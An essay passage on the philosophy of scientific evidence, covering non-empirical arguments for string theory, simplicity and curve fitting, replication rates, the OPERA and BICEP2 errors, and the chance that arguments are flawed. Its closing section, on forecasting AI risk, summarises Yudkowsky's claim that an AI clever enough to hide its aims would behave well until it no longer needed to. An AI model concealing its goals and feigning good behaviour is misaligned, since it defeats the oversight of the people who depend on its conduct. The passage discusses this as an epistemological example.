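Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the model assumes a theory is more probable if it has fewer rivals, which an empiricist would dispute. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so a theory with 99 rivals need not have a 1% chance of being right.

Van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample in which ten theories are equally likely and five of them share an assumption. If somebody rules out one of those five, the probability of the shared assumption falls from 50% to 44%. He argues that this should lower the probability of each of the other four to just under 10%. But the shared assumption became less probable only because one theory was ruled out, so he counts the same evidence twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each of the nine remaining theories rises to 11%.

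The point about lottery tickets is harder to answer. Confidence in an untested theory should depend on the combined probability of its rivals, and one serious rival should worry scientists more than a hundred far-fetched ones. Counting rivals is a reasonable substitute for estimating that probability only if they are about equally plausible.

The support may also be tiny. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Menon (2018) argues that the model can't guarantee more than negligible support. If the chance that rivals are few were 1% instead of 30% in the example above, a failed search would raise confidence only from 10.7% to 11.6%. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replies that a successful research field can plausibly start from more favourable figures. If so, much of the support comes from the field's past successes.

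Whether a theory counts as a rival also depends on the requirements it must meet. Rovelli points out that people who work on loop quantum gravity call it "the only game in town" too, because they start from different assumptions. A physicist who insists on extending the methods of particle physics will find few rivals to string theory, but one who gives up that requirement may find several.

### The dispute over testing

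In December 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* to the idea that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory needs no experimental test. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and said that if nothing would, the theory is not scientific.

Dawid replies that he never proposed to do without tests, and attributes part of the dispute to the word "confirmation". Philosophers who use Bayes' rule say that evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory even slightly more probable, whereas physicists usually mean that the evidence establishes the theory beyond reasonable doubt. Dawid's arguments apply only to theories that will make testable predictions once people understand them well enough. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, adds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle such arguments,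 so science doesn't need the new method that Ellis and Silk called for.

Rovelli thinks the Bayesian vocabulary hides an important distinction. People routinely trust their lives to Newtonian mechanics, but "no sensible person" would trust theirs to a prediction from string theory. He also complains that string theorists count only the evidence in their favour. They had led people to expect deviations from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at the LHC and light supersymmetric particles, none of which has been found. If finding them would have raised confidence in string theory, not finding them must lower it.

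Rovelli is right that the missing particles should lower confidence in string theory, but whether they lower it "dramatically", as he says, depends on how firmly the theory predicted them. Suppose light supersymmetric particles were 60% likely if string theory is right and 50% likely if it isn't. Their absence then has a likelihood ratio of 40/50, or 0.8, and would lower a confidence of 50% to about 44%.

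### Believing a theory and working on it

A physicist can reasonably spend years on a theory that is probably wrong if success would matter enough. Philosophers place such decisions in the *context of pursuit*, and Cabrera applies the idea to the dispute about string theory in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*. *Scientific Promise* (2026) argues that a theory's promise depends largely on its capacity to solve empirical problems, which depends on whether anyone can test its predictions. String theory does poorly by that standard.

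Dawid thinks the question of whether to believe an untested theory is unavoidable, because the strongest reason to work on a theory is that it is likely to succeed. He adds that fundamental physics aims at knowledge, so a well-founded probability is worth having for its own sake, much as it is worth knowing that an impact from space probably killed the dinosaurs. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that string theorists have become more cautious and now tend to defend the theory in public as worth pursuing, not as probably correct. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) holds that non-empirical arguments can change people's confidence and priorities, but generally not which theories the data allow.

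Daniele Oriti, another physicist who works on quantum gravity, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that researchers should develop as many complete rivals as possible, even to well-supported theories. A rival can suggest tests that supporters of the main theory would never have thought of, and a rejected theory may still be partly true. Oriti considers developing rivals especially important when experiments are scarce.

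The model supports that advice. If nearly everyone works on one theory, we should expect a search for rivals to fail whether or not rivals exist, as in the example where confidence rose only to 33%. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, agrees that accepting his arguments gives scientists a reason to pursue alternative programmes, not to suppress them.

### Applying the arguments to other theories

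The arguments would be worthless if they supported every theory. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid find that they don't support modified Newtonian dynamics, which changes the laws of motion, instead of positing dark matter, to explain how galaxies rotate. Its supporters can't claim unexpected explanatory success, because dark matter is a known alternative. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superdeterminism, the idea that experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the particles they measure.

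However, Nowry (2024) argues that the case for Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, could have been as good as the case for string theory. Physicists have since abandoned the aether. One such example is compatible with Dawid's claim that the arguments raise a theory's probability without settling whether it is true, but several would make it hard to think they provide substantial support.

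Cosmic inflation is a harder case because it has some supporting data. According to this theory, the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second near its beginning. Alan Guth proposed it around 1980 partly to explain why the universe looks so uniform, and it was later found to explain the small variations in density from which galaxies grew. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, considers this an impressive case of unexpected coherence. But he thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives, because physicists are still working on several.

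Wolf also rejects the argument from past success in the case of inflation, disagreeing with Dawid and Casey McCoy. He thinks the argument is most convincing when well-tested theories would be inconsistent without the new one. Inflation explains puzzling features of the standard account of the universe, but that account is consistent without it.

Recent work on string theory tries to replace the failed search for alternatives with a proof. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) studied *scattering amplitudes*, the formulas from which physicists calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. They began with accepted principles, such as the requirements of relativity, and added two assumptions. The first is that, as collision energy rises, the probability of a strong deflection falls faster than any inverse power of that energy. The second is that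 certain parts of the formula equal zero only where consistency requires it. The only formulas that met all these conditions were two from the late 1960s that belong to string theory.

This is much better evidence that rivals are few than decades of failed searches, but only among theories that satisfy the assumptions. Ordinary quantum field theory violates the assumption about strong deflections, so the proof does not apply to it. Cheung and colleagues call the assumption about zeros their least conservative. The result also covers only a simplified calculation, not all of string theory. Anyone who accepts the proof should consider the string formulas at least as probable as the assumptions, but experiments have tested neither.

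*Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) uses different assumptions and reports strong evidence for the same conclusion, but says that part of the derivation is still missing. In Caltech's *String theory emerges from almost nothing*, Clifford Cheung calls the 2025 result "very suggestive", although it isn't experimental evidence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (2026), Sabine Hossenfelder, a prominent critic of string theory, said that one of these papers strengthened the case for it, but other physicists disagreed.

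### When simpler theories predict better

Physicists often trust a theory because it is simple. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, finds that this preference has outlasted every reason people have given for it. Kepler, for instance, derived the spacing of the planets' orbits from the five regular solids nested inside one another, which was beautiful but wrong. Krizek (2017), in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*, writes that simplicity is very subjective unless someone specifies how to measure it.

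Curve fitting provides a measure. Suppose that two quantities have a straight-line relationship, and somebody takes ten measurements with random errors. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point. The following table shows how far each misses by on average, adding up the squared distances and taking the typical squared error of one measurement as the unit:

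| | Straight line | Curve through every point |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 2 | 10 |
| Total miss on the ten original measurements | 8 | 0 |
| Total miss on ten new measurements at the same places | 12 | 20 |

The flexible curve fits the old data perfectly but predicts the new data worse. On average, each adjustable number lets a curve fit one unit of random error in the old measurements. This moves the curve away from the true relationship and adds one unit to its error on new measurements. A curve's error on the old data therefore understates its error on new data by an average of two units for each adjustable number.

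The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a general version of this in 1973, and the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober explained its importance for theories in 1994. Akaike estimated how well a family of curves will predict new data as

$$\log L - k$$

where *L* is the probability of the old data according to the best-fitting curve in the family, and *k* is the number of adjustable numbers. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the straight line scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the flexible curve scores 0 − 10 = −10. If the true relationship had been strongly curved, the line would have missed by much more, and extra adjustable numbers would have been worth their cost.

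Forster and Sober stress that this result depends on assumptions about the world. The new data must come from the same process as the old, under similar conditions, and the errors must be well behaved. Akaike's estimate is generally reliable only with plenty of data. It estimates predictive accuracy rather than truth, so with a few noisy measurements a straight line may predict better than a curve of the correct shape. It doesn't help assess string theory, which has no measurements of its own to fit, and it doesn't show that a simple law will still hold at 10¹⁵ times the energy of any experiment.

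Bayes' rule gives a separate reason to favour theories with less freedom. If one theory requires a quantity to be 7, and another allows any whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probability, then a measurement of 7 favours the first theory by 100 to 1. If the second theory allowed only 1 to 10, the ratio would be 10 to 1. Profumo objects that in fundamental physics nobody has good grounds for choosing the range.

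He finds a similar problem with *naturalness*, the principle that a theory shouldn't need finely adjusted numbers to match observations. How finely adjusted a theory seems depends on which of its numbers one treats as fundamental. Many physicists nevertheless relied on naturalness when they predicted what the LHC would find.

### The Higgs boson, SU(5) and supersymmetry

In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a field that gives certain particles their mass. The theory implied a new particle, now called the Higgs boson, and two teams at the LHC announced its discovery on 4 July 2012. According to Dawid and colleagues, physicists had trusted the general mechanism since the 1980s because they saw no alternative, though they had no particular confidence in any one version of it. They also had the kind of argument that Wolf finds missing for inflation. Without the Higgs boson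 or something like it, the equations for colliding W bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, gave probabilities greater than 1 at high energies.

Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the SU(5) theory in 1974. It combined the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one and explained why a proton's charge exactly balances an electron's. It implied that protons eventually decay, and by the early 1980s calculations gave them an average life of at most about 10³¹ years. Experimenters in an Ohio salt mine watched 3,300 tonnes of water, containing about 10³³ protons, for 80 days. More than twenty protons should have decayed, but the team reported in 1983 that it had seen none decay in the predicted way, into a positron and a pion. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan raised the minimum lifetime for this kind of decay to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. The original SU(5) theory is therefore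 wrong, though some larger unified theories survive.

Under supersymmetry, a theory physicists developed in the 1970s, every known kind of particle has a heavier partner. Partners light enough for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to produce would have explained, without fine-tuning, why the Higgs boson isn't far heavier. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010, and its experiments have found no partners. In the simplest scenarios, they have excluded partners of the gluon, the carrier of the strong force, up to about 2,500 times the mass of a proton, and partners of the top quark up to about 1,400 times. These results count heavily against the expectation of light partners that drew many physicists to supersymmetry, but they do not refute the theory, because partners that are heavier or harder to detect could still exist.

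One clear success in three cases doesn't mean that such theories succeed a third of the time, because nobody chose the three at random. Suppose physicists had once trusted 20 untested theories, of which 5 later passed their tests. If textbooks mentioned all 5 successes and only 1 of the failures, readers would think that 83% of the theories had passed, when only 25% had. Critics who remembered mainly the failures would underestimate the success rate.

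To measure the success rate fairly, someone would have to list the untested theories that most specialists trusted in, say, 1980, using only what they wrote at the time, and then count how many have since passed a test. They would also have to decide what counts as one theory. The general Higgs mechanism would count as one success, but nearly all of its detailed versions would be failures if counted separately.

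## Comparing these routes with observation

Observation can go wrong, which people often overlook when they compare it with reason or testimony. A fair comparison needs observation's failure rate, but most attempts to measure it have covered a single discipline and fairly few studies. The SCORE project was much broader. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), and one part tried to repeat findings from across the social and behavioural sciences.

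### How often published findings hold up

The SCORE team drew papers at random from 54 journals and repeated the studies that it had the resources and staff to repeat. These covered 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the plan for each replication in advance. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

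*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the 274 findings, or 55%, were again statistically significant in the same direction. A result is statistically significant if one that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Counting each paper once, the rate was 49%. Another 40% of papers showed no clear effect the second time, and 10% showed a clear effect that went against the original. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so what had seemed to explain about 6% of the variation explained about 1%.

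The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, ranging from 29% to 75% across the 13 measures the team tried. The most generous measure pools the new data with the old, so it partly counts the original study as evidence for itself. Tim Parker, a biologist who took no part in SCORE, told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that a rate of about half was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

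A failed replication doesn't always mean the original finding was false. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so if the true effects are small, some replications will have missed them. The team also selected only positive results, which are more likely to have overestimated an effect by luck. And it isn't always clear what would count as the same study. If a 2009 experiment on American voters used Barack Obama as an example of a president, a replication could use Obama again or whoever is president now. The choice depends on a theory about why the original worked, so Duhem's point about experiments applies here too.

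In these cases, the original researchers usually recorded correctly what their participants did, but wrongly concluded that the pattern was a general one. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and that their studies detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly find an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses. They will report 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so 64% of their positive findings are true. If they try several ways of analysing the data and publish the one that gives a positive result, the false positive rate might rise to 10%. Then, even if nobody invents any data, they will report 80 true effects and 90 false ones, and only 47% of their positive findings will be true.

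Theorems in a leading mathematics journal seem much more reliable than this, since the errors Browning and colleagues found were mostly trivial. Part of the reason is that a sound proof covers every case, whereas a social scientist has to generalise from a sample.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists have better instruments and larger samples than social scientists, but their observations can also mislead them. In September 2011 the team running OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had made the neutrinos 730 km away, near Geneva, and sent them through the Earth's crust. The team had measured the distance to within 20 cm and synchronised the clocks at both ends with GPS satellites and atomic clocks. More than 15,000 neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier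 than light would have, as the physicist Matt Strassler recounts. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) put their speed at 20 parts per million above that of light.

The result was six standard deviations from the speed of light, a gap that random error would produce only once or twice in a billion experiments. Many physicists still didn't believe it, partly because it conflicted with relativity and partly because of evidence from a supernova. In 1987, neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had been 20 parts per million faster than light, they would have arrived more than three years before it. This evidence wasn't decisive, because OPERA's neutrinos had over a thousand times as much energy.

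Bayes' rule explains why the doubters could be reasonable. Suppose somebody gives faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new timing experiment has an unnoticed fault that makes neutrinos look this early. The result has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, so it raises the probability to at most about 1 in 1,000. The "once in a billion" figure barely affects this calculation, because it covers random error and not faults.

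In November 2011 the OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed any doubt about when each one had set out. The neutrinos still arrived early. The following month, the team began to re-measure the delay in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal underground, and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced this to a badly connected cable. Less light was getting through, so the receiving electronics took longer to register each light pulse. The detector's clock therefore ran late, and the detector recorded each neutrino as arriving too early.

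The team found a second fault that had the opposite effect. An oscillator in the clock ran fast by about one part in eight million, which added up to 74 nanoseconds to the recorded times by the end of each 0.6-second cycle. Only the cable could have made the neutrinos look early. To find out when it had come loose, the team used cosmic-ray muons, which sometimes pass almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped around August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, after a technician reconnected the cable. The fault had therefore affected the whole measurement.

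In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), the neutrinos arrive 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is less than the uncertainties in the measurement. By then ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos from the same beam and found nothing unusual. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's more than 15,000, which had been timed with a faulty clock. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that in a new run in May 2012, 25 neutrinos arrived within 0.1 nanoseconds of the expected time, give or take about 2.5.

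### Gravitational waves and dust

OPERA's fault was in the equipment, but BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, seems to have worked perfectly. Researchers used it to look for a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If inflation happened, it should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left such a pattern.

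After three seasons of observing, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) reported a strong signal in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*. They expressed it as *r*, the ratio of the strength of gravitational waves to that of density variations in the early universe. Their best estimate was 0.20, seven standard deviations from zero. To check the telescope for faults, they had split the data in various ways and subtracted one half from the other, which cancels any real signal from the sky, and found very little left over.

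But dust in our own galaxy also gives off polarised microwaves. The dust models the team examined predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain the measurement, and a comparison with data from an earlier telescope at another frequency gave slight evidence against dust. The team still warned that nobody had measured dust well enough to rule it out as the source of the whole signal.

The Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes that observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, detected the signal too. In *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015), its team found no reason to trust one instrument more than the other, but by then thought that dust accounted for a significant part of what both had detected. Data from the Planck satellite made it possible to measure how much, because Planck had observed the whole sky at seven frequencies and dust is much brighter at the highest of them.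 In *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015) combined the measurements, found strong evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves, and concluded that *r* is probably below 0.12. Physicists have since lowered that limit to about 0.03 and still disagree about whether there is a weaker signal below it.

### What a repeat has to change

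In both cases the first repetition reproduced the mistaken result. Repetition reduces random error, but it can expose a fault only if it replaces the faulty part.

| Check | What changed | What stayed the same | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA with short pulses | The timing of the beam | OPERA's clock and cable | Neutrinos still early |
| ICARUS | The detector and its clock | The beam | Speed of light |
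| Keck Array | The telescopes | The frequency and the patch of sky | Same signal |
| Planck | The range of frequencies | The patch of sky | Mostly dust |

Conditional independence matters here too. Two readings from the same clock can share an error, like two witnesses who read the same newspaper, and a second kernel with the first one's bug won't catch that bug. In each case somebody has to guess where the mistake might be before they can choose a useful check, so repeating an observation well takes reasoning about the instrument. That reasoning then has to be tested with a new measurement. Physicists who distrusted OPERA's result were right, but they couldn't say what was wrong with it until somebody measured the fibre.

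Both teams corrected their mistakes within a year, while the mistake in Kempe's proof stood for eleven years. But the teams' results were famous, and hundreds of physicists wanted to check them. Most of the papers SCORE examined had been in print for years before anybody tried to repeat their studies.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

BICEP2's seven standard deviations measured how unlikely the signal was if there were no gravitational waves *and* the team had understood everything else that shines in that part of the sky. Any argument has a similar limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability of the disaster if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

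$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The probability to believe in is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's own figure. Counting cases shows where the extra risk comes from. Among 100 million arguments like this, 99.9 million are sound, and we should expect a disaster in about a tenth of one case. The other 100,000 are flawed, and 1,000 disasters follow. Making the calculation more precise, so that it gave one in a trillion, would change nothing that matters.

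The least certain number here is the risk if the argument is flawed. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, which gives a total of just over one in a million. If that risk were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion. A sensible estimate is usually the risk a person would have assigned without the argument. On that basis, an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can reduce a risk by a factor of at most about 1,000, however small the calculated risk is.

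If the estimated risk is 30%, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. For the same reason, Hume's doubts about a proof mattered most when confidence was close to 100%. One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out.

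They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and people should accept the expert's figure of one in a billion, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million gives a total of about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the expert's figure.

Lotteries show that very small probabilities can sometimes be trustworthy. The chance that a given ticket wins may be one in ten million, and the chance that the machine is faulty is certainly higher. But a fault is not particularly likely to favour that ticket, so the possibility of one hardly changes the ticket's probability of winning. A flaw matters only when it would make the event much more likely.

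The possibility of a bug matters when a program tests whether a number is prime. If the program works, an odd 300-digit number chosen at random that passes 20 rounds of the test has at most about a 3 in 10¹⁰ chance of being composite. If there is a one in a million chance that a bug makes the program pass everything, the chance that the number is composite rises to about 1 in 2,900. Only about one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime, so in a billion tests a working program would pass about 2.9 million primes, and the thousand tests with the bug would pass nearly 1,000 composites.

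The remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of both being flawed is 1 in a million, and the risk in the worked example falls to about 1 in 90 million. If the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the risk falls only to about 1 in a million.

### How often arguments fail, and how

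Ord and colleagues think that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low for most arguments. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the estimate from a statistical model is that they would have retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if readers had scrutinised every journal as closely as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, though they have strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

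"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to a particular case, and a calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The paper's example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers knew the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

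Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth is 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion, has been used as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated how long a molten Earth would take to cool to its present state. His arithmetic was correct, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the interior. The failure may instead have been in his model. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin had assumed, and many geophysicists now think that this mattered more than radioactivity.

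Their other example is a mistake of observation. For more than 30 years, biologists looking through microscopes counted 48 human chromosomes when there are 46, and repeated counts did not correct the number.

The case closest to their worked example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One analysis behind the report put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without apparent harm. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

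In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the report's argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could be alive on a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The report's reassuring conclusion therefore held up, just as the four-colour theorem turned out to be true although Kempe's proof had failed. But anyone who had relied on the original argument was right by luck.

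Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Accepted theory implies that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and some made by cosmic rays would long ago have become trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If they lost their charge too, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should treat such evidence, quotes Mangano as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

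Ord and colleagues admire this layered argument but think it can't support a number like that. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the whole argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of destroying the Earth if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for being sure of that. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't help distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 10⁻⁴⁰.

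### Checking a source without using it

OPERA's physicists checked one clock by comparing it with others that they had to trust. Philosophers have asked whether anyone can show that a whole source of belief, such as perception, is reliable without relying on that source at some point.

Thomas Reid argued against philosophers who trusted reason but wanted proof before they would trust their senses. He wrote that reason and perception "came both out of the same shop", so if their maker had supplied one faulty product, he might have supplied two. Any argument for the senses has to use reason. An argument for reason does too, which makes it circular, like settling whether a man is honest by asking him.

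Reid's argument is a good reply to someone who distrusts only the senses, because it leaves them no principled reason to exempt reason from the same doubt. But it doesn't show that reason and perception deserve equal trust on every question, since a common origin is weak evidence of equal reliability. In the Wason selection task, for example, people easily see which card shows a 7, but most fail to see that they should turn it over. Reid's argument supports trusting both faculties at first and then adjusting how much we trust each in light of experience.

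In the 1980s and 1990s, the American philosopher William Alston examined attempts to show that perception is reliable. Suppose somebody tries to do this by keeping a record with entries such as "I seemed to see a cup, and there was a cup" and "I seemed to see a door, and there was a door." The second half of each entry also comes from perception. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. The argument doesn't beg the question in the ordinary way, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises, but nobody could accept the premises without already relying on perception.

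Alston argued in 1986 that such a record can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable, because people can have justified beliefs about cups before they have any view about perception in general. But someone who gazes into a crystal ball can keep a similar record by consulting the ball twice. By 1993 Alston had examined the main attempts to avoid the circle and thought they all failed. He settled for the practical conclusion that it is reasonable to keep using a well-established way of forming beliefs unless it seriously conflicts with itself or with others.

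The crystal ball seems less of a threat than this suggests, because some circular tests are harder to pass than others. A gazer who asks the ball whether it was right will hear "yes" whether or not it was, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. But people with unreliable eyes would often reach for a cup they see and touch nothing, so a lifetime of successful reaching is evidence for good eyesight, even though touch is also a sense. It can't exclude a perfectly consistent illusion, which would produce the same experiences. Only a low prior probability counts against such an illusion, as with the hypothesis that bread will turn poisonous at midnight.

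Testimony is easier to check independently than perception is. People can test much of what they hear by observing, as when someone who hears that a shop is open walks there to look, but they can test observation only with more observation and some reasoning about it. This may be the best argument for ranking observation first.

### Two views of empiricism

Norton defends observation's special place without basing it on the human senses. In *small-e empiricism*, experience is a physical process that continuously connects people with the thing they want to know about, and a camera or a neutrino detector will do as well as an eye. The patches of light and dark on a photograph support a claim about where a planet was that night. Many such claims support the claim that the planet moves under a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Scientists can correct a result by retracing the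 stages of the process, as the OPERA team did when they worked back from the detector to a cable.

Norton grants that such support is fallible but thinks philosophers have made too much of this, since strong support by definition seldom fails. He holds that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, make such inferences good, and that those facts also need support from experience.

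This raises a worry about where the support begins. In a 2024 book, Norton answers that the results of science support one another like the stones of an arch. Coherentists hold a similar view, but Norton requires every result to connect with experience somewhere. Norton also says that other ways of learning about the world have failed, and have only endorsed results that experience had already secured. This is an argument from a track record, so it is open to counterexamples. Physicists' confidence in the Higgs mechanism before 2012 might be one, though the theory that included the mechanism had passed many tests.

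Alexander Bird, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks views like Norton's are unstable. In *Against Empiricism*, Bird argues that nobody can reasonably be both an empiricist and a scientific realist, someone who thinks successful science describes even unobservable things more or less correctly. In Bird's view, people are drawn to empiricism by *internalism*, the idea that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer's own mind. Realists have to give up internalism, Bird argues, because scientists rely on far more than any one of them has in mind. Bird concludes that empiricists should be sceptics about science, so anyone who trusts science should reject empiricism.

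The argument seems strong against empiricists who start from sensations. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could not have justified their result from what each had experienced. But Norton has already given up internalism, since a physical process can connect a detector with a neutrino whether or not anyone is thinking about it. Bird could reply that this removes the reason to call the view empiricism. The view would then be a claim about which processes carry information about the world, and a reliable witness's testimony might qualify as easily as a thermometer reading.

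### Forecasts about cases nobody has observed

The dispute has practical consequences when people forecast something without precedent, such as what highly advanced AI would do. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. His 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* answers people who would rather extrapolate from well-behaved AI systems. In it, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, points out that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of their money. He says that predicting the same for the next investors is pure observation and that doubting it is mere theory. His opponent replies that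 nobody has observed the step from past payments to future ones. An honest fund and a fraud would both have paid out so far, so people have to tell them apart using what else they know about funds and frauds. Similarly, an AI system clever enough to hide its aims would behave well until it no longer needed to. Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is right for something like the mass of an electron, where people know nothing else relevant, and that the more complicated argument isn't automatically better.

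A reviewer of the dialogue objected that hardly anyone argues as the spokesman does. Other critics say that people reason badly when nothing corrects them, and there is evidence for this. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that simple rules for extrapolating trends had beaten most of them. Extrapolation does rely on a theory, as Yudkowsky says, but this doesn't make a rival theory reliable, and the formula for flawed arguments applies to both. Suppose each argument has a 40% chance of failing, and the risk would be 5% if it did. An argument that disaster is 99% likely then justifies a probability of about 61%, and an extrapolation that puts it at 0.1% justifies about 2%. The gap is still wide, and closing it would take evidence about how likely each argument is to be flawed. Forecasts about unprecedented events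 lack that kind of feedback.
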